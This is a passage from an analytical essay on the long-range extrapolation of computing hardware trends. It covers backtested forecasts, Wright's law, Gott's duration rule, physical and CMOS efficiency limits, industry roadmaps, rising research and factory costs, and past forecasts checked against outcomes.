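The dataset contains almost no evidence about 30-year forecasts. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond include every horizon up to 73 years and find similar results. But only five of their series are long enough for a 30-year forecast, even with the short fitting window: transistors, memory chips, magnesium, aluminium and American milk. Together they allow 59 such forecasts, 44 of them about milk. Milk is also the only technology with enough data to use 30 years to predict the next 30. It improves by about 2% a year with very little volatility, so it is a poor guide to chips.

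The rest of the sample isn't much closer to computing. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are classified as chemicals and only four as hardware: transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes. Many of the chemical series come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they stop just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the cost of making chemicals. The hardware series end too early to include the slowdown of the 2010s.

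The choice of technologies also produces a selection effect. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by looking at each complete series, including the years forecast in the backtest, which nobody forecasting at the time could have seen. The 13 they excluded include crude oil, corn, Brazilian ethanol and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year. Restricting the sample makes sense for studying how improving technologies behave, and computing hardware is certainly one of those. But a technology that improved for a while and then got worse might fail the overall test and drop out of the sample, which would make trends look more durable than they are.

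The assumption of constant drift is another weakness, because the series contain several structural breaks, or lasting changes in the rate of a trend. Farmer and Lafond reply that their errors already include the effects of such breaks, which were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. That is a good answer for horizons up to 20 years, but if the drift keeps changing, errors at longer horizons can grow faster than the formula predicts.

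Nordhaus's figures for computation per dollar suggest that this may have happened in computing. If yearly shocks to this measure were as volatile as those to transistor prices, and *θ* were 0.63, growth over a ten-year period should typically differ from the long-run average by about 0.10 a year in logarithms. For the six periods between 1945 and 2006, the typical difference was about 0.19. The comparison is rough because it applies the volatility of transistor prices to computation per dollar. The slowdowns after 2005 would make the difference even larger.

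### Forecasts checked against later data

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, describes a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and then forecast the counts up to 2018. All the actual counts fell inside the prediction intervals. This is encouraging, but the forecast covered only four years, and growth in transistor counts has slowed less than growth in any other measure of hardware.

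Farmer and Lafond's own forecast for solar panels provides a longer check, and they published it before most of the results came in. The panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. With a drift of −0.10, the central forecast for 2023 works out at about $0.30, with a 95% range from about $0.07 to $1.26. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the typical cost in 2023 at $0.26 per watt in 2020 dollars, which would be slightly lower in the forecast's 2013 dollars. The central forecast was very close after ten years, but the range was so wide that the cost was likely to fall inside it anyway.

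Baumgärtner and Farmer write that, in hindsight, forecasters could clearly have predicted the fall in solar costs much earlier by extrapolating the trend. They add that a few people did so and received little attention. Those early forecasts mean the claim is not based on hindsight alone, but solar is the example people remember because it turned out so well. Nuclear power emerged at about the same time and became more expensive.

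### Trends that fade

In the backtest, progress at longer horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast. The difference was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that there was evidence of a real bias. Research on forecasting in other fields gives reason to take that evidence seriously.

In 1985, Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie published a method that damps a trend, so that the forecast growth becomes a little smaller each year. They tested it on 1,001 series from a forecasting competition run by the statistician Spyros Makridakis. Damped trends gave better forecasts than straight ones, especially at the longer horizons. However, the forecasts for yearly data extended no more than six years ahead, and most of the series came from business and economics.

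Damping greatly changes a 30-year forecast. If the yearly fall in the logarithm of transistor prices shrinks by 2% each year, the central forecast drops from a 3.3 million-fold fall to about 69,000-fold, just below the bottom of the range for independent shocks. If it shrinks by 5% each year, the forecast is only 1,700-fold, and prices will never fall by more than about 13,000-fold. These percentages are only illustrations, because a competition with six-year horizons cannot establish the right amount of damping for chips. But a forecaster would struggle to detect even 2% damping in a few years of noisy prices.

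A cost trend can fade when only part of the cost is falling. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the cost of wind turbines fell by 4% a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm didn't fall at all. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar, the panels and the other costs both fell by about 12% a year, so they expect the cost of solar power to keep falling. The same arithmetic applies to a computer whose processor gets cheaper faster than its memory, power supply or cooling.

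LessWrong's *Technological forecasting* objects more broadly to extrapolation because an exponential curve looks just like the early part of an S-shaped curve that later levels off at a ceiling. This is true, but it doesn't tell a forecaster where the ceiling is. In an Oxford thesis on S-curves, Wagenvoort (2026) found that the standard ways of fitting them put the ceiling too low. Wagenvoort also notes that energy forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the technologies that mattered most. Assuming an early ceiling is therefore no safer than assuming endless growth.

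Even a method that corrects for this leaves a lot of uncertainty. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, forecast with 90% probability that solar panels will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year by 2050. The top of that range is 16 times the bottom, even though the forecast extends only about 25 years. The forecast is of how much solar energy people will use, not its price.

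### Wright's law

Costs may fall because manufacturers gain experience, not simply because time passes. In a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, Theodore Wright found that cost fell by a constant percentage each time the total number of aircraft ever built doubled, a relationship called Wright's law or the experience curve. In this literature, "Moore's law" often refers more loosely to a steady exponential fall in the cost of any technology over time, rather than to the doubling of transistor counts.

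Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared several such rules in an earlier backtest and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the exponential trend close behind. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison using the random-walk approach. They excluded two of the 53 technologies, DNA sequencing because they had no production data and electric cookers because production had not grown. The forecast errors from Wright's law and the exponential trend were usually similar in direction and size, and Wright's law was only slightly more accurate.

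Lafond and colleagues also gave the Wright's law forecasts the actual production figures for the years being forecast, an advantage no real forecaster would have, because they wanted to test the relationship between production and cost. Somebody using Wright's law to predict the price of a chip in 2056 would first have to predict how many chips the industry will make by then.

The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If the logarithm of cumulative production grows by *r* a year, and the logarithm of cost changes by *ω* for each unit of that growth, then the logarithm of cost changes by *ω* × *r* a year, which is an exponential trend in cost. For transistors, *ω* was −0.85, so each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by about 44%. With *r* at 0.58, Wright's law implies a drift of −0.49, almost the same as the −0.50 measured directly. Cumulative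 production also grows more smoothly than yearly production, so the data rarely show how costs respond when growth in cumulative production suddenly slows.

That becomes important over 30 years, because production growth can slow. Growth of 0.58 in logarithms is 79% a year, and 30 more years of it would multiply the cumulative number of transistors by about 38 million. If growth fell to 20% a year and Wright's law held, transistor prices would fall about 100-fold instead of about 2.7 million-fold. A forecaster using only the trend over time would not change the projection.

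The gap is much smaller for solar energy. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind kept expanding at current rates, they would supply all useful energy by about 2036, so the expansion has to slow down. If the old trend continued, solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Under Wright's law and plausible scenarios for slower expansion, it would cost $12 to $15. The difference is well within the uncertainty of either forecast.

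Nobody has settled which law is right. Cheaper products attract more buyers, so falling costs may be causing production to grow, rather than the reverse. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Christopher Magee and others, who measured experience by the number of patents and found that costs kept falling exponentially even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. Nine years later, Baumgärtner and Farmer still call the best method "an open question".

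### How long a trend can be expected to last

Another argument is based only on a trend's age, not its growth rate. Moore published his first observation in 1965, so Moore's law was 61 years old in 2026. According to this argument, a trend that has lasted 61 years will probably last many more years.

J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, turned this intuition into a formula in *Nature* in 1993. He assumed that observers have no reason to think they are seeing something at a special moment in its lifetime.

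1. The observer arrives at a random point in the total lifetime, so the fraction that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.
2. If Moore's law lasts at least 30 more years, its total lifetime will be at least 91 years. The 61 years so far would then be at most 61/91 of the total.
3. The chance that a random fraction is below 61/91 is 61/91, or 67%.

In general, something of age *a* has an *a*/(*a* + *b*) chance of lasting at least another *b* years. By the same reasoning, there is a 95% chance that its remaining life is between 1/39 of its present age and 39 times that age. For Moore's law, that means a remaining life of about 19 months to 2,400 years.

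Gott's best-known example is the Berlin Wall, which he visited in 1969, when it was eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique by the physicist Carlton Caves, quotes Gott's account that he told a friend the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. The Wall came down 20 years later.

The Lindy effect, which the writer Nassim Taleb popularized, is the related idea that the life expectancy of things that don't physically age, such as books or ideas, rises with the time they have already lasted. Gott's formula is one version of it. Other versions raise the same fraction to some power. The right power depends on how common very long lifetimes are, and a forecaster can't determine it from the trend's age. Squaring the fraction would lower the chance for Moore's law from 67% to 45%, and taking the square root would raise it to 82%.

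Caves returned to the rule in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), arguing that both of its usual derivations are flawed. Before observers learn something's age, it may be reasonable to treat the fraction of its lifetime that has passed as random, but learning the age can change that. Gott's rule would give a 90-year-old a 50% chance of reaching 180, which is absurd because we know how long people live. The rule gives sensible answers only if, before learning the age, the observer considers lifetimes of every scale, from days to millions of years, equally plausible.

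Defenders of the rule can accept this and treat the rule as a starting point for people who know nothing else. In that case, better information should override it, and for chips there is plenty, including the size of atoms and the rising cost of factories. Defenders might reply that experts have often been wrong about such limits, and that the rule at least protects against too much confidence in their arguments.

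The moment of observation isn't random either. People ask whether Moore's law will last because it has become important, and they ask more often when it seems to be in trouble. They are more like someone who visits a wall because of reports that it is about to fall than someone who happens to pass it.

The probability also depends on which trend is counted. If "Moore's law" means the two-year doubling, it began in 1975 and has a 63% chance of lasting another 30 years. The slower growth in processor price-performance that Coyle and Hampton found after 2015 is only about 11 years old, which gives it a 27% chance. In 2004, clock speeds had been rising for about 60 years, so the rule would have given them a 67% chance of rising for 30 more. They stalled within about a year. One failure doesn't disprove a 67% forecast, but the rule didn't account for the heat problem that processor designers already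 knew about in 2004.

A forecaster who accepts Gott's rule has to widen the range for transistor prices. The random-walk formula leaves out the possibility that the trend will end, but under Gott's rule a 61-year-old trend has a 20% chance of ending within 15 years. After 15 years on the central path, prices would have fallen only about 1,800-fold. If they then stopped falling, the 30-year fall would be a tenth of the smallest fall in the widest range above.

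## Physical limits and the rising cost of each improvement

Physics and economics can supply some of the information that the random-walk formula and Gott's rule leave out, namely how a chip works and what the next one will cost to develop. If hardware doubles every 18 to 30 months, a 30-year projection needs 12 to 20 more doublings, and Moore's two-year rate needs 15. For the trend to last until the mid-2050s, that many doublings must be physically possible, and somebody must be willing to pay for them.

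### The least energy a computation can use

A computer turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and a cooling system can remove heat from a chip only so fast. A chip at that limit can do more calculations per second only if each one uses less energy.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out a minimum. When a computer erases a bit, it takes a memory that could be in either of two states, 0 or 1, and puts it into one fixed state. The memory has become more orderly. Total disorder cannot decrease, according to the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must become more disordered, which normally means that they take up heat. The least heat per erased bit is

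*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could erase about 350 billion billion bits. The limit assumes that the computer erases the bit extremely slowly, and erasing it faster takes more energy.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts the Landauer limit into FLOP per joule. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one loses 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. This gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Today's chips reach about 10¹³, so efficiency could improve by a factor of 3 million, or between 21 and 22 doublings, before hitting the limit. On these figures, the Landauer limit does not rule out even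 the fastest 30-year projection.

The estimate is generous, and Forethought calls the essay a rough research note. Random heat would keep flipping a bit held in place by only the Landauer energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times that much energy, which would remove three to seven of the doublings. Real circuits also discard many more than 10 bits per operation.

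An earlier paper, *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), estimated that the efficiency trend would reach the Landauer limit within 15 to 60 years. In its most pessimistic case, every transistor in an Intel processor discards a bit each time, and the processor's efficiency is only about a thousandfold below the limit. That gap would close in under 18 years if efficiency doubled every 1.57 years. It would take about 30 years at the slower rate since 2000, which Ho and colleagues give as a doubling every 2.7 years.

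### The limit for today's transistors

Almost every processor uses CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) transistors, which have a much tighter limit. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated this limit by adding up the two main uses of energy in a calculation.

1. **Switching transistors.** This takes the energy per switch times the number of switches. They put the first between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. For the second, they started from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch at any moment, so the minimum is 30. The maximum of 3,000 allows for ten times as much circuitry, with little saving from idle transistors.
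2. **Charging wires.** This takes the capacitance per metre of wire × the length of each wire × the number of wires × voltage². Wires may shrink along with transistors, and the voltage might fall from about 0.7 volts to somewhere between 0.6 and 0.1. Capacitance per metre has hardly changed since 2007, and they allow for at most a tenfold improvement.

At the middle of each range (on a logarithmic scale), transistor switching and wiring each use a little over 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP. A forecast based only on transistors would therefore put the efficiency limit about twice as high.

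Ho and colleagues drew values at random from all the ranges and got an average limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for 16-bit numbers is a sixteenth of that, 2.9 × 10¹⁴. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from 2022, achieves about 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement, or 7.7 doublings. The range within one standard deviation is 41-fold to about 1,040-fold, or 5.4 to 10 doublings.

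So CMOS probably has room for about half the doublings that Moore's two-year rate would produce in 30 years. At 2.7 years per doubling, efficiency would reach the limit about 21 years after the H100, in the early 2040s. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while their power rating doubled only every 15 years. Those rates imply that efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years. If that continued, it could reach the limit sooner, around 2034.

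A limit on energy efficiency doesn't immediately limit price-performance, because electricity is a small part of the cost. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and running it at full power for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips eventually became free, the total cost would fall only elevenfold, because the buyer would still pay for electricity. If efficiency also rose 207-fold, to the CMOS limit, the total improvement would be about 2,300-fold, or just over 11 doublings, which is fewer than the 12 in the slowest of the 30-year projections.

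Price-performance series that leave out electricity could keep rising after the full cost of computation stops falling. Switching from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could also add as many as four doublings, but that gain can't be repeated.

### How much smaller transistors can get

The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon, so each takes up about 10,000 square nanometres, or a square 100 nanometres on a side. Doubling the density every two years for 30 years would leave each transistor 0.31 square nanometres. That is roughly the area of one face of the smallest repeating unit in a silicon crystal, which is 0.54 nanometres across and contains eight atoms. Nobody can build a working transistor of the present kind in that space, so Moore's law cannot continue for another 30 years on a single layer of silicon of constant size.

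Ho and colleagues put the minimum width of a transistor at 2.5 to 15 nanometres, based on published estimates of how small its parts can get. Packing such transistors edge to edge would allow 5 to 11 more doublings of transistor density on one layer. Real chips would get fewer because they need space for wires.

*Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), an article in the newsletter Always Be Curious, describes the names of manufacturing generations, such as "2-nanometre", as marketing, because they stopped matching any dimension on the chip years ago. The names make engineers seem much closer to the atomic scale than they are. In a current "2-nanometre" design, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart, or some 90 silicon units.

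On-chip memory has been harder to shrink than logic. Processors keep the numbers they are working on in SRAM, which stores each bit in a cell that usually has six transistors. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, used an SRAM cell of 0.021 square micrometres in its 5-nanometre generation of 2020. The cell was the same size in the main version of its 3-nanometre generation three years later, although the logic circuits were much denser.

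This matters because a chip needs both logic and memory. If memory takes up half of a chip and doesn't shrink, doubling the density of the logic makes the whole chip only a quarter smaller. The stall may be easing, though. TSMC promises that its next major generation, A14, will increase logic density by a factor of 1.23 and the density of a typical mixed chip, half of which is logic, by a factor of 1.2. The second figure would be only about 1.1 if memory and other circuits stayed the same size.

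### What the industry's roadmaps promise

Imec, a Belgian research institute that works with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and their suppliers, publishes the best-known long-range plan. The dimensions in the table come from the Tom's Hardware article *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Designers build logic circuits from standard blocks called cells. The height of a cell multiplied by the spacing between gates roughly measures the area a circuit needs.

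| Generation | Expected | Gate spacing | Cell height | Density gain over the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Now | 48 nm | 132 nm | |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.26 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.23 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 1.25 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1.38 |

Density rises 3.25-fold over the 12 years, which is 1.7 doublings, or one every seven years. At this rate, logic would become about 19 times as dense in 30 years, compared with 33,000 times at Moore's rate.

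The gates barely move closer together after 2030, and most of the gain comes from shorter cells. Imec expects that from A7 onwards manufacturers will stack the two kinds of transistor in a CMOS circuit instead of placing them side by side. The table already includes the space this saves. Each pair can be stacked only once, and imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* mentions concern in the industry about how many generations the design will last.

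The dates are also uncertain. In 2024, SemiWiki projected stacked transistors for around 2029. Imec's roadmap now puts them in 2033, and a version that Wccftech describes puts them in 2034 and moves the A3 node from 2038 to 2040.

TSMC's plans go only to 2029, but they are firmer because customers design products around them. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), A14 will use 25% to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed, or run 10% to 15% faster at the same power. It should enter production in 2028, about three years after N2. If every later generation improved as much in the same time, logic density would double every ten years and energy efficiency every six or seven. TSMC (2026) announced a smaller step for 2029, A13, which will save another 6% of area.

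On-chip memory keeps improving, but slowly. According to Always Be Curious's interpretation of imec's roadmap, its density will rise from about 40 to 300 megabits per square millimetre by 2041, doubling roughly every five years.

None of these plans covers 30 years. The chapter on conventional chips in IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024) covers 15 years. Imec's main roadmap also ends about 15 years from now, with a generation called A2 in 2041, and the version in Wccftech reaches 2046. Roadmaps have also been too pessimistic. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported that engineers working on the IEEE roadmap expected traditional scaling to end around 2024. Even so, in the most detailed plan for the first 12 years, denser logic provides fewer than two of the 15 doublings a forecaster might want by the mid-2050s.

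### The research needed for each doubling

Moore's law has kept going partly because the industry has spent more and more on it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measures this increase by dividing the research spending of chip makers and their equipment suppliers by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives an effective number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold, while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed about the same. Research productivity, meaning each researcher's contribution to the growth rate, therefore fell to about one eighteenth of its 1971 level. It declined by 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years.

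Keeping transistor density growing steadily has thus taken more and more research effort. If research productivity keeps falling at the same rate, sustaining Moore's law for another 30 years will require 7.7 times today's annual effort by the end of that period. That increase is large but not absurd. A world economy growing by 3% a year would be 2.4 times as large by then, so chip research would need a bit over three times its present share of output. However, this calculation may be too optimistic, because the data end in 2014 and density now grows much more slowly than it did in the period they cover.

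Factories have become more expensive too. According to Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Anyone who projects Moore's law for 30 years because it has held for so long should also project Rock's law, since those factories produced the trend. Over 30 years, the cost would multiply by 181. Samsung announced a $14 billion factory in 2015, and at that rate its counterpart in 2045 would cost $2.5 trillion.

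Rock's law has a poorer record than Moore's, though. Factory costs levelled off for a time in the late 1990s. In 2025, TSMC put its planned investment in Arizona at $165 billion, for six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. That is at most $27.5 billion per factory. Under Rock's law, a factory that cost $14 billion in 2015 would have cost $79 billion by 2025. Factories differ in size, so this is a rough check, but it suggests that costs have recently doubled in about ten years rather than four.

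A more expensive factory doesn't raise the cost of each transistor if it makes enough additional transistors. If a factory's output of silicon stays the same while density doubles every two years (Moore's law) and the cost of a factory doubles every four (Rock's law), the factory cost of each transistor halves every four years. This is how transistors could get cheaper for decades while both laws held. If density doubles only every seven years, as in imec's roadmap, and Rock's law holds, the factory cost of each transistor rises nearly tenfold over 30 years. Even if factory costs double only every ten years, the factory cost of each transistor falls by only a little more than half over the same period. The slowdown in density is therefore a bigger threat to cheap computation than rising factory costs alone.

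### Where the growth in training compute comes from

Better price-performance explains only about a quarter of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Developers got the rest by buying more chips and running them for longer. Both raise spending, because the cost of a run normally includes the share of the chips' working life that it uses.

Lengthening training runs can sustain growth in computation only for a short time. Going from one month to one year multiplies computation by 12, about as much as two years of recent spending growth would. Beyond a certain length, starting later on better chips gives more computation. If a model has a fixed deadline and the chips a developer can afford improve exponentially at a rate *g* per year, a run of *T* years has to start *T* years before the deadline, on older chips, so its total computation is proportional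 to *T* × e^(−*gT*). This is largest when *T* = 1/*g*.

If price-performance improves by 49% a year and nothing else changes, *g* is 0.40 and the best run lasts two and a half years. If the budget also grows 3.5-fold a year, the best run lasts about seven months. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI made this argument in *The Longest Training Run* (2022) and concluded that runs would probably stay under about 15 months.

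That leaves spending. By the *Financial Times*' count, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. If their investment kept growing by 77% a year, it would pass today's world output of about $120 trillion a year in about nine years, or in about ten if the world economy grew by 5% a year. Spending therefore has to slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy well before 2056. Not all of this money goes on AI chips, but the same limit would apply to any large part of it.

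Epoch AI tried to allow for this in a 2022 projection. Training compute was doubling every six months at the time. Epoch gave a 75% weight to a scenario in which that pace could continue for another 8 years, 20% to one with 12 years and 5% to one with 18. After that, compute would double about every 20 months, roughly the rate of Moore's law. The median projection for the largest training run in 2050 was about 1.8 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

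But this treats Moore's law as the safe rate to fall back to. Ho and colleagues later calculated that if the world used its entire 2021 energy supply to run CMOS chips at the median efficiency limit, it could do about 10³⁵ FLOP in a year with 16-bit numbers. That is less than Epoch's projected run. With 4-bit numbers, the run would take about 8% of the world's energy supply, equal to roughly a third of the electricity the world now generates. Epoch warned that its figures were projections rather than predictions, and that Moore's law might break down. Still, the comparison shows that a 30-year extrapolation can run into limits that don't appear in the historical data.

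### Possible ways around the limits

Chipmakers are responding largely by building bigger packages. A printing machine can expose only about 860 square millimetres of silicon at once, an area called a reticle, but manufacturers can connect several chips so closely that they work almost as one. TSMC now makes packages of 5.5 reticles. It plans packages of 14 reticles in 2028, which would hold about 10 large processors and 20 stacks of memory, and packages of 40 reticles in 2029. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* sets a target of a trillion transistors in one system by 2030. Starting from the 336 billion in NVIDIA's Rubin, reaching that target would mean doubling the number of transistors about every two and a half years, so packaging could keep the transistor count close to Moore's law for a while.

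This improves price much less, because seven times as much silicon costs roughly seven times as much to make. It also gives off more heat. Wafer size is another limit. A standard wafer, the disc of silicon on which manufacturers print chips, has an area of about 82 reticles, so there is room for only one more doubling after 2029. The main benefit is that data travels a shorter distance. In Imec's roadmap, the bandwidth of memory beside the processor rises 200-fold between A14 and A2. That would help because slow growth in memory bandwidth holds back many AI calculations.

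More specialised chips can also save energy, but Ho and colleagues' CMOS limit already assumes that designers remove most of the overhead that specialisation would cut. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle, while Ho and colleagues estimate that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip works on 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times the minimum, so cutting the excess could yield about three doublings. Adding these doublings to the 7.7 would count them twice. A chip with only multipliers would also be useless if AI developers switched to a different kind of algorithm.

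Reversible computing is the only known way to get below the Landauer limit, according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*. An ordinary AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible input pairs, so you can't tell from a 0 which pair went in. Losing that information uses energy. A reversible gate keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs. The circuit also has to charge and discharge its wires gradually, so that it recovers the electric charge it uses instead of letting it turn into heat.

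A reversible computer has no known minimum energy use, so Ho and colleagues leave reversible computing out of their estimate. But running slowly to save energy takes more chips. Suppose that running a reversible version of the H100 at half speed would halve the energy per operation. To do the same work in the same time, a buyer would need a second $30,000 chip and would save $1,500 in electricity. Reversible computing makes sense only if chips become very cheap compared with power. That could happen over 30 years, but manufacturers would first have to redesign the hardware completely, and forecasters can't predict from past trends when they will.

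AI might make up for falling research productivity. Forethought describes a feedback loop in which AI systems design better chips, and those chips run more capable AI systems. If AI could do the work of chip researchers, the industry might get its 7.7-fold increase in effort without hiring anyone. That would address the falling productivity described by Bloom et al., but not the physical limits described by Ho et al. Forethought uses Epoch's estimate that the current technology can improve by only about another 200-fold, however capable the designer is. To go further, AI would have to help engineers replace CMOS, and testing new materials and building factories takes time even when ideas are plentiful.

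Finally, the industry has a habit of meeting its target. A new generation of chips needs printing machines, chemicals and design software from dozens of companies, all ready in the same year, because a supplier that finishes early has no customers and one that finishes late delays everyone else. From the 1990s, chip makers published shared roadmaps, based on Moore's law, that set out what each supplier needed to have ready and when. Each company invested because it expected the others to. On this view, the long record of improvement is evidence about how the industry is organised as well as about the technology, and the industry is still organised this way.

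But coordination works only while the target is affordable. The usual interval between major generations has already lengthened from two years to three. Companies also no longer agree on which tools to use. Intel plans to use ASML's newest printing machines, called High-NA, from its next generation. TSMC has no plans to use them before 2030, and its deputy co-chief operating officer, Kevin Zhang, called them "very, very expensive". Imec thinks the 2038 generation might need an even more advanced machine. ASML will find it harder to pay for developing one if TSMC, its largest customer, has skipped High-NA.

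## Old long-range forecasts compared with what happened

Engineers have predicted the end of chip scaling for about as long as other people have extrapolated the trend, and the target dates of many forecasts of both kinds have now passed. A forecast that uses hardware progress to predict when AI will arrive needs separate scores for its hardware and AI predictions, because the hardware has sometimes arrived on time without the AI.

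### Predictions that chips would stop shrinking

The robotics researcher Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, describes a wave of warnings in the mid-1970s. The finest details on a chip were then about 3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across, barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them. Experienced engineers wrote that random variation in the number of impurity atoms would soon spoil most transistors, that neighbouring wires would corrupt each other's signals and that chips would give off too much heat. Manufacturers responded with shorter-wavelength light, lower voltages, better insulators and a more precise way of implanting the impurities. According to Moravec, these solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, but the engineers who published the warnings had hardly noticed them because their job was to perfect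 the existing process.

Hiroshi Iwai, a transistor researcher at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, later listed the limits his field had once expected. The last column of the table gives a date by which manufacturers had passed each one.

| When engineers expected the limit | Smallest transistor gate | Main reason | Passed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 1 micrometre | Short transistors would not switch off properly | 1990 |
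| Early 1980s | 0.5 micrometres | Electrical resistance at the transistor's ends | 1995 |
| Early 1980s | 0.25 micrometres | Electrons leaking through the gate's insulation | 1998 |
| Late 1980s | 0.1 micrometres | Several problems at once | 2003 |

Gates are now about 0.015 micrometres long, so even the smallest of these predicted limits was more than six times too large. This is a good reason to distrust any single argument that scaling must stop at a particular size. However, these examples include only barriers that engineers got past, not the ones that held.

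In 1996, articles in scientific magazines and major newspapers warned that progress in electronics might end in only a decade. Moravec thought they were wrong, and chips did keep shrinking. Yet heat, one of the problems those articles raised, ended Dennard scaling about nine years later. Moravec was also wrong about what would replace the transistors of 1998. He expected switches based on the interference of electron waves to make circuits more than a thousand times denser, but that increase came with ordinary silicon transistors.

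### Clock speeds and disk prices

The industry's own experts have also greatly overestimated progress. The 2001 *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, which they produced jointly, projected that processor clocks would rise from 1.7 GHz that year to 6.7 GHz in 2007 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. Fast desktop processors in 2016 ran at a little over 4 GHz, about a seventh of the forecast.

The same roadmap was badly wrong about the clock speed of high-performance processors but nearly right about their transistor count. It projected nearly 9 billion transistors for 2016, and Intel's largest server processor that year had about 7 billion.

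The cause of the error, heat, was public knowledge. At a conference in February 2001, Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned that if existing trends continued, processors would by about 2005 give off as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor. He meant that designers would have to change course. Because the roadmap set targets, it treated heat as one more problem for suppliers to solve on schedule. Later editions cut the projected growth in clock speed from about 20% a year to 8% and then 4%.

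In a 2009 forecast, Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, and Chang Soo Kim asked whether any new kind of memory could replace the hard disk by 2020. They calculated that if the density of data on disks kept growing by about 40% a year, a small drive with two platters would hold about 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40. In 2020, such drives held about 2 terabytes, and disk storage cost roughly $20 a terabyte instead of the projected $1.

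This forecast covered only 11 years, used a long record of growth and came from someone who knew the technology very well. Continued growth depended on new recording methods, especially one that heats each spot on the disk with a laser while writing to it. Seagate didn't ship drives of that kind in large numbers until about 2024. Past growth in disk density had also come from a series of new methods, but no one could tell from the trend whether the next one would be ready on time.

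### The price of a brain's worth of computation

Moravec is the best-known forecaster to have used hardware progress to predict when AI would arrive. His method requires an estimate of how much computation a human brain does, which he based on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

1. The retina processes about ten images a second, and makes about a million detections of edges or motion in each.
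2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10 trillion operations a second, a tenth of his 1998 figure. He wrote that if hardware kept improving at the same rate, this much computing power would be available in a $10 million machine "before 2010" and in a $1,000 one "by 2030". In his 1998 essay, he predicted that hardware meeting the higher estimate would be available "in cheap machines in the 2020s".

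In 2001 Kurzweil used a figure 200 times higher still, 20,000 trillion operations a second. Yudkowsky reports that Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in 2023.

| Forecast | Operations per second and price | Machine for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 trillion for $10 million before 2010 | Virginia Tech's System X, 2003: 10.3 trillion for $5.2 million | About six years early |
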